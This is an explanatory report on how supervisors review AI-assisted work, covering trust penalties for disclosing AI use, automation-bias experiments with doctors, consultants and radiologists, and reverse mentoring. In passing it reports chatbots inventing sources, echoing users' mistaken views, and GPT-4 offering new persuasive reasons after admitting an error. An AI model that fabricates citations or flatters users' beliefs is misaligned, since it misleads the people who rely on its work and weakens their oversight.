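People who admit to using AI can lose trust even when the other person wants honesty. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who disclosed AI use were trusted less across tasks ranging from data analysis to art, whether they were supervisors, subordinates or professors. The paper reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

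Schilke and Reimann found that rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss, and neither did making disclosure mandatory or voluntary. Butler and colleagues note that the penalty persisted even when the person said they had used AI only for proofreading. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who viewed technology favourably.

In a 2026 paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the same two researchers examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They give the example of a human resources manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may first see this as a departure from how people normally do the job, then doubt her commitment to the work, and finally doubt that the shortlist reflects her own judgement. In the researchers' experiment, disclosure worsened all three perceptions in that order, and trust fell as a result.

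Some loss of trust in the work is useful. A partner who hears that an associate used a chatbot for a memorandum should check more of the cited cases than she otherwise would. But it is a problem for oversight if she trusts the associate less for disclosing it, because an associate who used the same chatbot and kept quiet would lose no trust.

If the penalty for using AI came mostly from AI being unusual, it should fade as AI spreads. How normal AI is at work may matter more than how familiar people are with it in general. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors, and rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who were probably more familiar with AI. But participants were judging as patients,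 who may want different things from a doctor than a manager wants from an employee.

### A company where almost everyone uses AI

Butler and colleagues repeated the code-review experiment, with changes, at Microsoft in late 2025. Each of 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece had labels showing whether its author had used AI to help generate it and whether the author was at the most junior level or a principal engineer. The researchers shuffled these labels at random.

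The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The effect size for competence was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the 0.31 in the earlier experiment. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code, whereas only 41% of engineers at the other company had tried its tool after a year.

The earlier results roughly predict this. If users of AI impose a penalty of 0.02 and non-users one of 0.46, then a workforce with 2.2% non-users should show an average of:

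0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 ≈ 0.03

But the two companies differ in more than AI use, and some Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the label, which was a single sentence. The researchers did not ask them about the label. At least some did notice it, since 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

An engineer's supposed rank did bias the same reviewers. They rated supposed principal engineers 0.18 standard deviations higher for competence, and rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to them. Senior and junior reviewers showed about the same bias. A junior employee who discloses AI use may therefore meet a sceptical reviewer even in a company where AI carries no stigma.

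A manager's experience with a tool also doesn't always remove the penalty. In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), some freelancers sorted images with recommendations from an AI tool and later rated other workers who had done the same job. Their pay depended on the accuracy of the worker they ended up with, so they had no financial reason to care how often that worker followed the AI. Yet accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's ratings slightly more than getting one answer wrong. On this task, though, good judgement may have seemed to mean making up one's own mind.

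### Evidence from real reviews

Much less research covers how supervisors review AI-assisted work than how they rate the people who produce it. No published study seems to have compared the errors that fluent and non-fluent managers find in AI-assisted work. A good study would record how long each manager spent reviewing, what share of known errors they found and how much work they sent back. It would also measure their fluency with AI tools separately from their domain expertise.

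The Microsoft experiment came fairly close. Of its four pieces of code, two had two known bugs each and a third had four. Some engineers left no comments even on the code with bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. Neither the AI label nor the author's rank changed the number of comments. But the paper doesn't report how many bugs the reviewers found, and a comment could be about a variable's name rather than a bug. Also, only about ten of the 447 engineers never used AI to write code, which is too few to settle the matter.

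Most of the field evidence comes from software companies, because their systems record every review. At the company that aimed to double its output, He and colleagues found that reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and that within months automated review covered more of the changes than human review did. Those records show how much attention people gave the code, but not which errors they missed.

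For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Among those who could compare their reviewing before and after AI-assisted code, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

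This shift could be good for oversight if automated checks catch the small errors and leave people with the questions that need domain expertise. Several interviewees saw it this way. But developers also described tiredness, shallow reviews and authors who hadn't taken proper care of their own submissions. Half of respondents said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. This is discouraging, because reviewing other people's work is one way a senior person might become fluent with the tools. All of these findings are self-reported, and the developers didn't say how many errors they let through.

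Recipients of AI-assisted work in other jobs have similar complaints. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 187 respondents (18.9%) described senders who didn't review the work themselves, leaving recipients to verify claims or redo it. One objected to AI-generated documents that arrived with a request to verify their accuracy, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" This respondent resented the disclosure because the sender had offered it instead of checking the documents. A manager who reacts badly to an AI label may sometimes be reacting, with good reason, to the sender's failure to check the work.

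### How a penalty hides what a supervisor needs to know

Staff who expect to be penalized for using AI can use it less or hide their use. Almog's experiment shows the first response. He hired 450 freelancers for the image-sorting job and told them that a human resources specialist's assessment would help decide who got further, better-paid work. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

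Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the specialist judging them could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they rejected recommendations that would have helped. They did this even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task. Telling them the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference. Process review can therefore make the work worse if staff think the reviewer is counting how much they rely on the tool.

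Hiding AI use does more damage to oversight. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that a person loses even more trust if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it, as the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains. But exposure is only a possibility. A worker who cared about nothing except reputation would hide AI use whenever:

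chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

If being caught hiding AI use loses staff twice as much trust as disclosing it, they lose less trust on average by hiding it whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. A supervisor who doesn't know the tool could make hiding more attractive by penalising disclosure more and by being less likely to recognise AI-assisted work. But most people also care about honesty, and no experiment has tested whether staff disclose less to such supervisors.

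Çıtak reports on a separate survey of 919 engineers from the competence penalty research. Their agreement that a manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale, so most expected little penalty. But 61% of those who expected a minimal penalty had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one.

Supervisors can miss more invented sources when employees hide their use of AI, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 reports, 60 of them AI-assisted, and those 60 contain a total of 30 invented sources. She knows that chatbots invent sources, so when an author mentions AI, she opens most of the report's references and catches 90% of the invented ones. In the other reports, she checks a few references and catches 20%.

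| | 50 of the 60 authors disclose | 15 of the 60 authors disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources in disclosed reports | 25 | 7.5 |
| Left after review | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Invented sources in undisclosed reports | 5 | 22.5 |
| Left after review | 4 | 18 |
| **Total left** | **6.5** | **18.75** |

Her detection rate falls from 78% to 38%, although she knows just as much about the tool and works the same way. She could bring the total down to three by checking every report as thoroughly as the disclosed ones, but she would spend much of her time on the 40 reports that people wrote without AI.

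Errors in the inputs are harder to recover from, because checking references won't uncover them and an analyst can't list the files he uploaded without revealing that he used a chatbot.

Requiring disclosure may not give managers the information they lack. Gai told HR Reporter that people who fear judgement may avoid AI or lie about how much they use it. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that if policies don't account for who can inspect the work, people will make the required disclosures but continue to conceal how they use AI. An analyst could truthfully label a report "AI-assisted" without mentioning that the chatbot chose all the sources.

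Gai recommends that employers judge output rather than process, and perhaps remove the "AI-generated" label. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian organisation, told the same publication that people should keep disclosing for now. Gai's advice makes sense for promotion decisions, which the label seems to bias, but it is worse for checking the work, because the label helps a supervisor decide what to verify. The same manager usually does both, so staff who expect disclosure to hurt their chances of promotion have a reason not to disclose when they submit the work.

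## Does training in AI tools or expertise in the work do more to catch errors?

Expertise in the work probably does more to catch errors than training in AI tools, though nobody seems to have compared the two in a single experiment. Very experienced radiologists are less likely than novices to follow wrong AI advice, whereas courses on AI have had mixed results. Most of the evidence comes from people who consulted an AI system themselves. A supervisor usually sees a colleague's finished draft, and may trust it more or less than a chatbot's answer.

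### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

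Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed whether the participant had considered the right diagnoses, given suitable evidence for and against them, and proposed sensible next steps.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
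| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because three of the six cases in the second group had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 29 points. Doctors who received a flawed suggestion would then have chosen the right diagnosis roughly six times in ten instead of nine. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed suggestions was probably larger still.

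The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors after a fairly long course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course helped a lot. The participants also had medical degrees, so the trial is just as much a warning about relying on domain expertise.

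A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether information about a model's accuracy helps doctors with similar training. The 72 doctors received suggestions from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three other language models. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

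This trial also had no untrained group, but it suggests that the doctors without ratings missed some errors they knew enough medicine to catch. A course can teach doctors that language models make mistakes, but that warning applies equally to every suggestion, while the ratings gave doctors a reason to doubt particular ones.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting, which consisted of videos and documents on how to use the tool effectively. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the results no longer show what AI can do, but they are still useful as evidence of how skilled people respond when a tool that usually works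 gives a wrong answer.

About half the consultants developed and marketed an imaginary shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at helping with. Graders gave their work an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI and 5.68 with GPT-4. Adding the overview raised the average slightly, to 5.86.

The rest worked on a problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Each consultant had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and a consultant who simply gave GPT-4 the instructions and all the material would get the wrong recommendation.

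| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants who used GPT-4 did worse than those who worked alone, and those who had received the overview did worst. The difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a gap this large a little less than one time in ten. This is too weak to establish that the overview did harm, but there is no sign that it helped people notice a wrong answer.

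If the harm was real, haste may explain it. Consultants with the overview finished about five minutes sooner than the other GPT-4 users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview was about getting good work out of GPT-4, and a lesson on checking its conclusions might have had a different effect.

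Lack of expertise can't explain most of the failures. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, about 84% of the GPT-4 users would presumably have found the right brand on their own. About one in seven of the GPT-4 users, and one in four of those with the overview, therefore got the problem wrong because they didn't apply expertise they had.

Grading the advice for coherence was closer to what a supervisor does. Business students and other consultants from the firm judged how clear and persuasive each piece of advice was without knowing the right answer. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence. Using GPT-4 raised this by 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. Wrong advice written with AI therefore scored about 7, higher than the average of just under 6 for correct advice written without AI.

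A partner who judged these memos by the quality of their arguments would have preferred many of the wrong ones. The graders were not told to solve the case, and some might have found the mistake if they had read the interviews. But a busy supervisor often reads a memo the same way, without going back to the source material.

### Training aimed at wrong answers

Training focused on AI's mistakes might work better than a lesson in prompting, but no published trial seems to have randomly assigned professionals to such training and then counted the errors they caught. The closest recent studies tested schoolchildren and students.

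In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter text introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The longer one, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its errors and gave advice on using it. The students then worked through eight mathematical puzzles alongside ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

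Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The text may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

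This kind of suspicion has a large downside when most answers are right. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and behaves as the students did.

| | After the short text | After the AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Right answers rejected (out of 90) | 17.2 | 33.2 |

The reviewer would catch less than one extra error and reject 16 more sound answers. A supervisor might think this worthwhile if a missed error could kill a patient and checking took two minutes, but not for routine reports. The rates come from only 36 students, so the true number of extra rejections could be much smaller or larger.

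The two groups together rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Students could reject an answer just by doubting it, but they needed mathematics to solve the puzzle themselves. A supervisor can send work back for someone else to correct, but she still has to judge whether the corrected version is right.

A longer, more practical course gave better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. For three of them, the researchers supplied a prompt that, unknown to the pupils, left out important information.

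Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

The practice may explain why this workshop worked when a four-minute text had not. But the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The final sample was 116 pupils aged roughly 13 to 15, and another 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether a senior doctor would gain as much, or whether the effect lasts longer than two days.

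Training can also improve the draft before a supervisor sees it. Chatbots tend to agree with the people who use them, and Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes often spread into the chatbot's advice. Teaching users about AI and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings, though it didn't eliminate the problem. If an analyst tells a chatbot that rents will rise and then asks for its view, his supervisor should not treat the reply as a second opinion. A supervisor who knows about this tendency can ask what the analyst typed first.

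Older research is more favourable to AI knowledge. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which reading a five-minute text made participants less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. They also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than the "extremely familiar" to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. However, following a recommendation is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong, and the familiar clinicians may have differed in other ways. Both studies also predate the wide use of chatbots at work.

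AI knowledge may change how people use a tool more than how much they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on language models but not how much. A firm that judged its training by whether staff used chatbots less could therefore miss improvements in how they used them.

### Confidence and AI literacy

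People who think they understand AI well can be worse at judging their own performance with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 American adults to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once for each. On average they solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5.

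The participants also filled in an AI literacy questionnaire, with separate scores for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who scored higher on any of the three were more confident in their answers. Those who scored higher on technical understanding also overestimated their results more, with a correlation of 0.21 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They expected to solve more problems than lower scorers expected to, but they did not solve more.

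A correlation of 0.21 is small. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged their scores. Critical appraisal, which sounds closest to what a supervisor needs, had no statistically significant relationship with either overestimation or the number of problems solved.

The study also measured whether participants could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is more relevant to finding errors. They rated their confidence in each answer after giving it. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from a typical participant, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This ability was weak in general and unrelated to any of the three literacy scores. People who rated their AI literacy highly were more confident overall but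 no better at sensing which answers to doubt.

A second study offered its 452 participants a bonus for accurate self-assessment. The 245 who used ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems on average, but those who worked without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9. ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three problems and their expectations by about the same amount, so it didn't make them more overconfident in this comparison.

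Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This claim is stronger than the data support, because the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI. Participants rated their own literacy, and people who think highly of their abilities will tend to rate themselves highly on both AI knowledge and logic. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI didn't reliably predict how they handled a chatbot or how well they did.

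Participants were also judging their own work. Supervisors may be less attached to a memo someone else wrote, and so better able to see its faults. The study is therefore a reason to be careful about choosing reviewers because they seem confident in their AI skills, but it doesn't show that fluent supervisors are poor reviewers.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Studies that compare people with different amounts of professional experience give clearer results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

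| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI rating was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as novices to rate the image correctly. A hospital that looked only at results from a tool that was working well could conclude that a junior radiologist was as safe a reviewer as a senior one.

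Even so, the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong, and people with moderate experience did only about five percentage points better than those with none. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a supervisor with only a few more years of experience than her staff may be little better than they are at resisting wrong suggestions.

These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the system was imaginary and the researchers chose both its errors and how often it made them. With only 27 radiologists in three groups, the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The researchers also couldn't assign experience at random, so the senior radiologists may have been more careful or more willing to contradict a machine. But the comparison is informative, because every radiologist saw both right and wrong ratings, and the image gave them independent evidence of the answer.

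A law partner who reads only a memo lacks such evidence, so her expertise will help most if she reads the cases or forms her own view of the problem before reading the associate's answer.

### How far AI helps outsiders

If AI could supply the expertise people lack, a supervisor would need less of it. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether it could by having employees at a large British firm do work from another occupation. Morris, in *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, identifies the firm as IG Group, a financial technology company, and says 78 employees took part.

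The task was to plan and then write an article for the company's website, which its web analysts normally did. Marketing specialists, who did related work, also attempted it, as did data scientists and software developers, whose jobs did not involve writing articles. Some participants could use the company's own AI tools and others could not (Fortune, 2026).

With AI, the marketing specialists performed as well as the web analysts, according to Charter, a publication about work. The technology specialists still performed worse than the analysts. AI narrowed the gap more for planning an article than for writing it, and more for people from a related occupation than for those from a distant one. The researchers call the point where AI stops helping a "GenAI wall".

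The data scientists and developers probably knew at least as much about software as anyone else in the experiment, yet they gained the least. Their technical knowledge apparently did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the work. But technical knowledge may be a poor measure of fluency with AI tools, since a developer can know a lot about programming and little about the mistakes chatbots make in writing.

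The experiment's groups were very small. SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* lists 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists, which leaves about 40 technology specialists, and each group included people with and without AI. The experiment also measured how well people produced articles, not how well they checked them. Someone who can't write a good article may still recognise a bad one, as many readers do.

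If reviewing follows the same pattern, a supervisor doesn't need to have done exactly the job she oversees. A head of marketing could probably review AI-assisted web articles fairly well, and a commercial litigator could probably review an employment brief. A software manager would be much less able to review either, even with excellent AI tools.

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), by the economists Artz, Goodall and Oswald, covers far more people but measures job satisfaction rather than how many errors bosses catch. It used surveys of American and British employees, who were more satisfied with their jobs when their boss was technically competent, for instance when the boss could do the worker's job if necessary. A satisfied employee may be more willing to admit doubts about a piece of work, which would help a reviewer, but that is speculation. The surveys also predate chatbots,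 so they can't show whether workers would be as satisfied under a boss who could do the job by hand but not with the tools her staff now use.

### Which knowledge helps with which error

Fluency with AI tools mainly gives a reviewer a reason to check work that looks fine, and she then relies mainly on domain expertise to see that it is wrong. How much she needs of each depends on the error.

| Error | What tool fluency adds | What domain expertise adds | How firm the evidence is |
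|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reason to look it up | Little, unless the claim is implausible | Court cases, but no experiment comparing reviewers |
| Real source, wrong account of it | A reason to read it | The ability to see that the account is wrong | Mostly reasoning from cases |
| Plausible but wrong judgement | Perhaps some caution, with mixed results from training | Better resistance, but far from full protection | Fairly good on the direction, weak on the size |
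| Something important missing | Some idea of what tools overlook | Knowledge of what should be there | Indirect |
| Wrong file or figures supplied to the tool | The right questions to ask | Recognition of large discrepancies only | Reasoning only |

The case for tool fluency is strongest for catching invented sources, but a supervisor can learn that chatbots invent sources without a 20-hour course. She also has to check for them, and the invented references at leading language-technology conferences suggest that people who know about the problem often don't.

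Wrong judgements are harder to catch because a quick search won't expose them. The mammogram experiment favours expertise for this task, but the trials with trained doctors show that much error can remain even when people have both medical knowledge and a course in AI. The Boston Consulting Group experiment suggests that expertise may not help if the reviewer accepts an answer before thinking about the problem. The missing information was in the interview notes, and most of the consultants who worked without AI found it there.

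None of the training studies tested whether AI literacy helps people notice omissions in someone else's work. It might help a little by teaching them that a chatbot can ignore part of its input, but knowing the subject probably matters more.

A senior lawyer with one free afternoon would probably gain more from seeing several examples of false citations and misdescribed cases than from a lesson in writing prompts. She already knows how to read a case, so she could apply what she learned immediately. A manager with no legal training would gain less from the same examples, even if he used chatbots often.

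## Can junior staff teach their supervisors to use and check AI?

Junior staff can probably teach supervisors to use AI tools, but there is little evidence that they can teach supervisors to check the output. A senior lawyer who wants to see how a chatbot invents citations may well ask an associate who uses one every day. This costs almost nothing, and the associate knows the firm's work. But the associate may have learned the tool by trial and error, and the senior lawyer will use what he teaches her to review his own memos.

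### General Electric's programme

ABA Journal's *Above the Trees* traces formal reverse mentoring, in which junior staff teach senior colleagues, to 1999 and Jack Welch, then chief executive of General Electric. The idea may be slightly older, since *Engagement, inclusion, knowledge sharing, and talent development* (Chaudhuri, Park and Johnson, 2022) reviews studies of it published from 1998 onwards.

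In its annual report for 1999, General Electric says it asked its top 1,000 managers to become "mentees" of 1,000 people who understood the internet, many of them new to the company. (Christianity Today's *Reverse Mentoring* puts the number of executives at "more than 500".) The pairs spent three to four hours a week browsing the web, evaluating competitors' sites and organising the managers' computers.

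General Electric's executives credited the programme with overcoming "fear of the unknown", the only real hurdle some of them had. They don't mention any test of what the managers had learned. Losing that fear probably helped a lot in 1999, when many managers mainly needed to see what was happening online. With chatbots, it can do harm as well as good, because a supervisor who is comfortable with one but doesn't know how it fails may check its work less than she did when it made her nervous.

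Many later programmes had other aims. *Why Junior Employees Should Mentor Senior Employees* (2021) quotes one of the first mentors at Pershing, a financial company, whose mentee mostly wanted to know how to connect with, recruit and keep younger people. Success with those aims is weak evidence that juniors can teach a technical skill.

### Satisfaction and tested skill

Reviewers have found little rigorous testing of reverse mentoring. Garg and Singh (2020), in *Reverse mentoring*, describe the academic literature as scarce and confined to vignettes and anecdotes. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that most of the 54 studies they reviewed were qualitative or conceptual. Romoli, Ercoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse mentoring in management*, reviewed 36 papers and still called the methods narrow. The outcomes in those papers are mainly knowledge transfer within pairs, employee engagement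 and retention.

Kirkpatrick's model, a common way to evaluate training, separates four levels of outcome. The last column applies them to a partner who takes lessons from an associate.

| Level | What it covers | Evidence for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the training and found it relevant | She says the lessons were worth her time |
| Learning | What they know or can do afterwards | She finds more planted false citations than before |
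| Behaviour | Whether they apply it at work | She opens the cited cases in real memos |
| Results | Whether the organisation benefits | Fewer false citations reach a court |

*Forward Mentoring* used this model to evaluate a reverse mentoring programme on cultural humility. The evaluators covered the first three levels with surveys, a focus group and a questionnaire three months later, but did not assess results. Their evidence on learning and behaviour was therefore self-reported.

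Studies of programmes in which students teach older adults to use computers have a similar weakness. In *Digital Literacy Training for Low-Income Older Adults Through Undergraduate Community-Engaged Learning*, one measure asked learners how far they agreed that "Your laptop skills have improved." Leedahl and Serrano (2019), in *EXAMINING THE SOCIAL AND TECHNOLOGICAL BENEFITS OF AN INTERGENERATIONAL PROGRAM*, surveyed 41 older adults before and after such a programme and found significant gains on parts of a digital competency scale. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence, but a survey is still a poor substitute for watching someone do the task. People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT, for example, overestimated their own scores.

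Junior staff seem able to teach ordinary software. *Reverse Mentoring and Intergenerational Learning in Nursing* (Madhavanprabhakaran, Francis and Labrague, 2022) describes a cancer unit with 21 nurses that introduced computerised patient charts. The younger nurses became "super users" and helped the older ones learn the system. The paper argues for reverse mentoring and doesn't test it, but its account is plausible. A charting system behaves the same way each time, so a nurse who has learned to enter a reading can usually see whether it worked. A supervisor can learn to get answers from a chatbot in minutes and still not know whether they are right.

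No published evaluation seems to have measured whether supervisors find more errors in AI-assisted work after lessons from their juniors.

### The junior consultants study

The closest AI research on this question is a 2024 paper by Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues, *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants who had used GPT-4 on a problem designed to mislead it, in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. The consultants had one or two years' experience and their managers had at least five, according to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*. The researchers asked the consultants whether using generative AI might create challenges in working with those managers, and how to deal with any challenges.

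Kate Kellogg explains in SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky* that the topic came from the consultants. They wanted to use the tool but didn't know how their managers would react. They expected managers to have several worries, and the researchers compared the consultants' remedies with those generative AI experts recommended.

| Worry | Juniors' remedy | Experts' remedy |
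|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | Managers review prompts and responses, and users learn to validate the output | Test the tool on each part of the job, and use a model that links to its sources |
| Nobody can explain how the model reached the answer | Explain the model's logic to managers | Don't use the tool where the work requires an explanation |
| The answer ignores the client's situation | Use the tool only where context doesn't matter | Connect the model to the relevant documents |
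| Users stop thinking for themselves | Train users to take ownership of their work | Change the interface so that it shows uncertainty or prompts users to reflect |

The researchers first criticize the juniors for not understanding the technology deeply. The juniors overestimated its accuracy, underestimated how well it could use background documents, and found its explanations convincing. Kellogg describes consultants asking GPT-4 whether the company insiders had really said that the women's brand was better. The reply would include an apology, an acknowledgment that they had not, and five other reasons for the same conclusion. The experts thought such replies gave only an illusion of transparency. A junior who trusted these replies might teach his manager to ask the chatbot to justify its answers, and she could mistake a persuasive reply for a check.

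The second criticism is that the juniors wanted to change what people do and left the system as it was. According to Kellogg, experts would call it "ridiculous" to have managers review every prompt and response, because there would soon be far too many. The third is that the juniors proposed remedies for a single project, such as a team agreement about when the tool is reliable. If each team makes its own agreement, each may have to discover the same fault. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) lists company-wide alternatives, including a shared library of effective prompts and a way to report incidents. A company can also require the developer to describe the model's limits and the quality of its data.

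The first of these criticisms matters most to a supervisor who wants to learn how to check a memo. She can't redesign the chatbot's interface, and usually neither she nor the associate decides what the firm demands of its suppliers. The questions may also have encouraged narrow answers, since people asked about working with a manager will naturally talk about the team.

The study has other limits. The researchers asked juniors what they would recommend, but didn't watch them teach or test what any manager learned. All the juniors worked for one firm and had used one early model. The researchers judged the juniors' advice against expert opinion at the time, some of which is open to question. For example, links to sources help only if somebody opens them, since invented references can have links too. The juniors' suggestion that managers read prompts is reasonable if the managers read a sample.

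Kellogg told SHRM that organisations "absolutely" have to let seniors learn from juniors but shouldn't rely on it completely. Hila Lifshitz says in Warwick Business School's *No short cuts to success* that senior professionals "require proper training", but warned in the SHRM interview that a conventional three-month course would be poorly suited to such a fast-changing technology. Both researchers preferred structured experiments, in which several teams try AI on their tasks in different ways and a central group compares the results.

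### Juniors in 2026

The consultants in 2023 had little prior experience of generative AI, and many juniors now have far more. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that the large American law firm allows its juniors 20 times as many hours as the doctors' course lasted in the Pakistani trials. It is unclear from the total how many of those hours juniors spend finding the tools' mistakes.

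Other juniors may still be learning much as the consultants did. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* notes that most clinicians trained before AI and report limited confidence in supervising its use. It argues that learners without teachers who understand AI will probably rely on "unsupervised experimentation".

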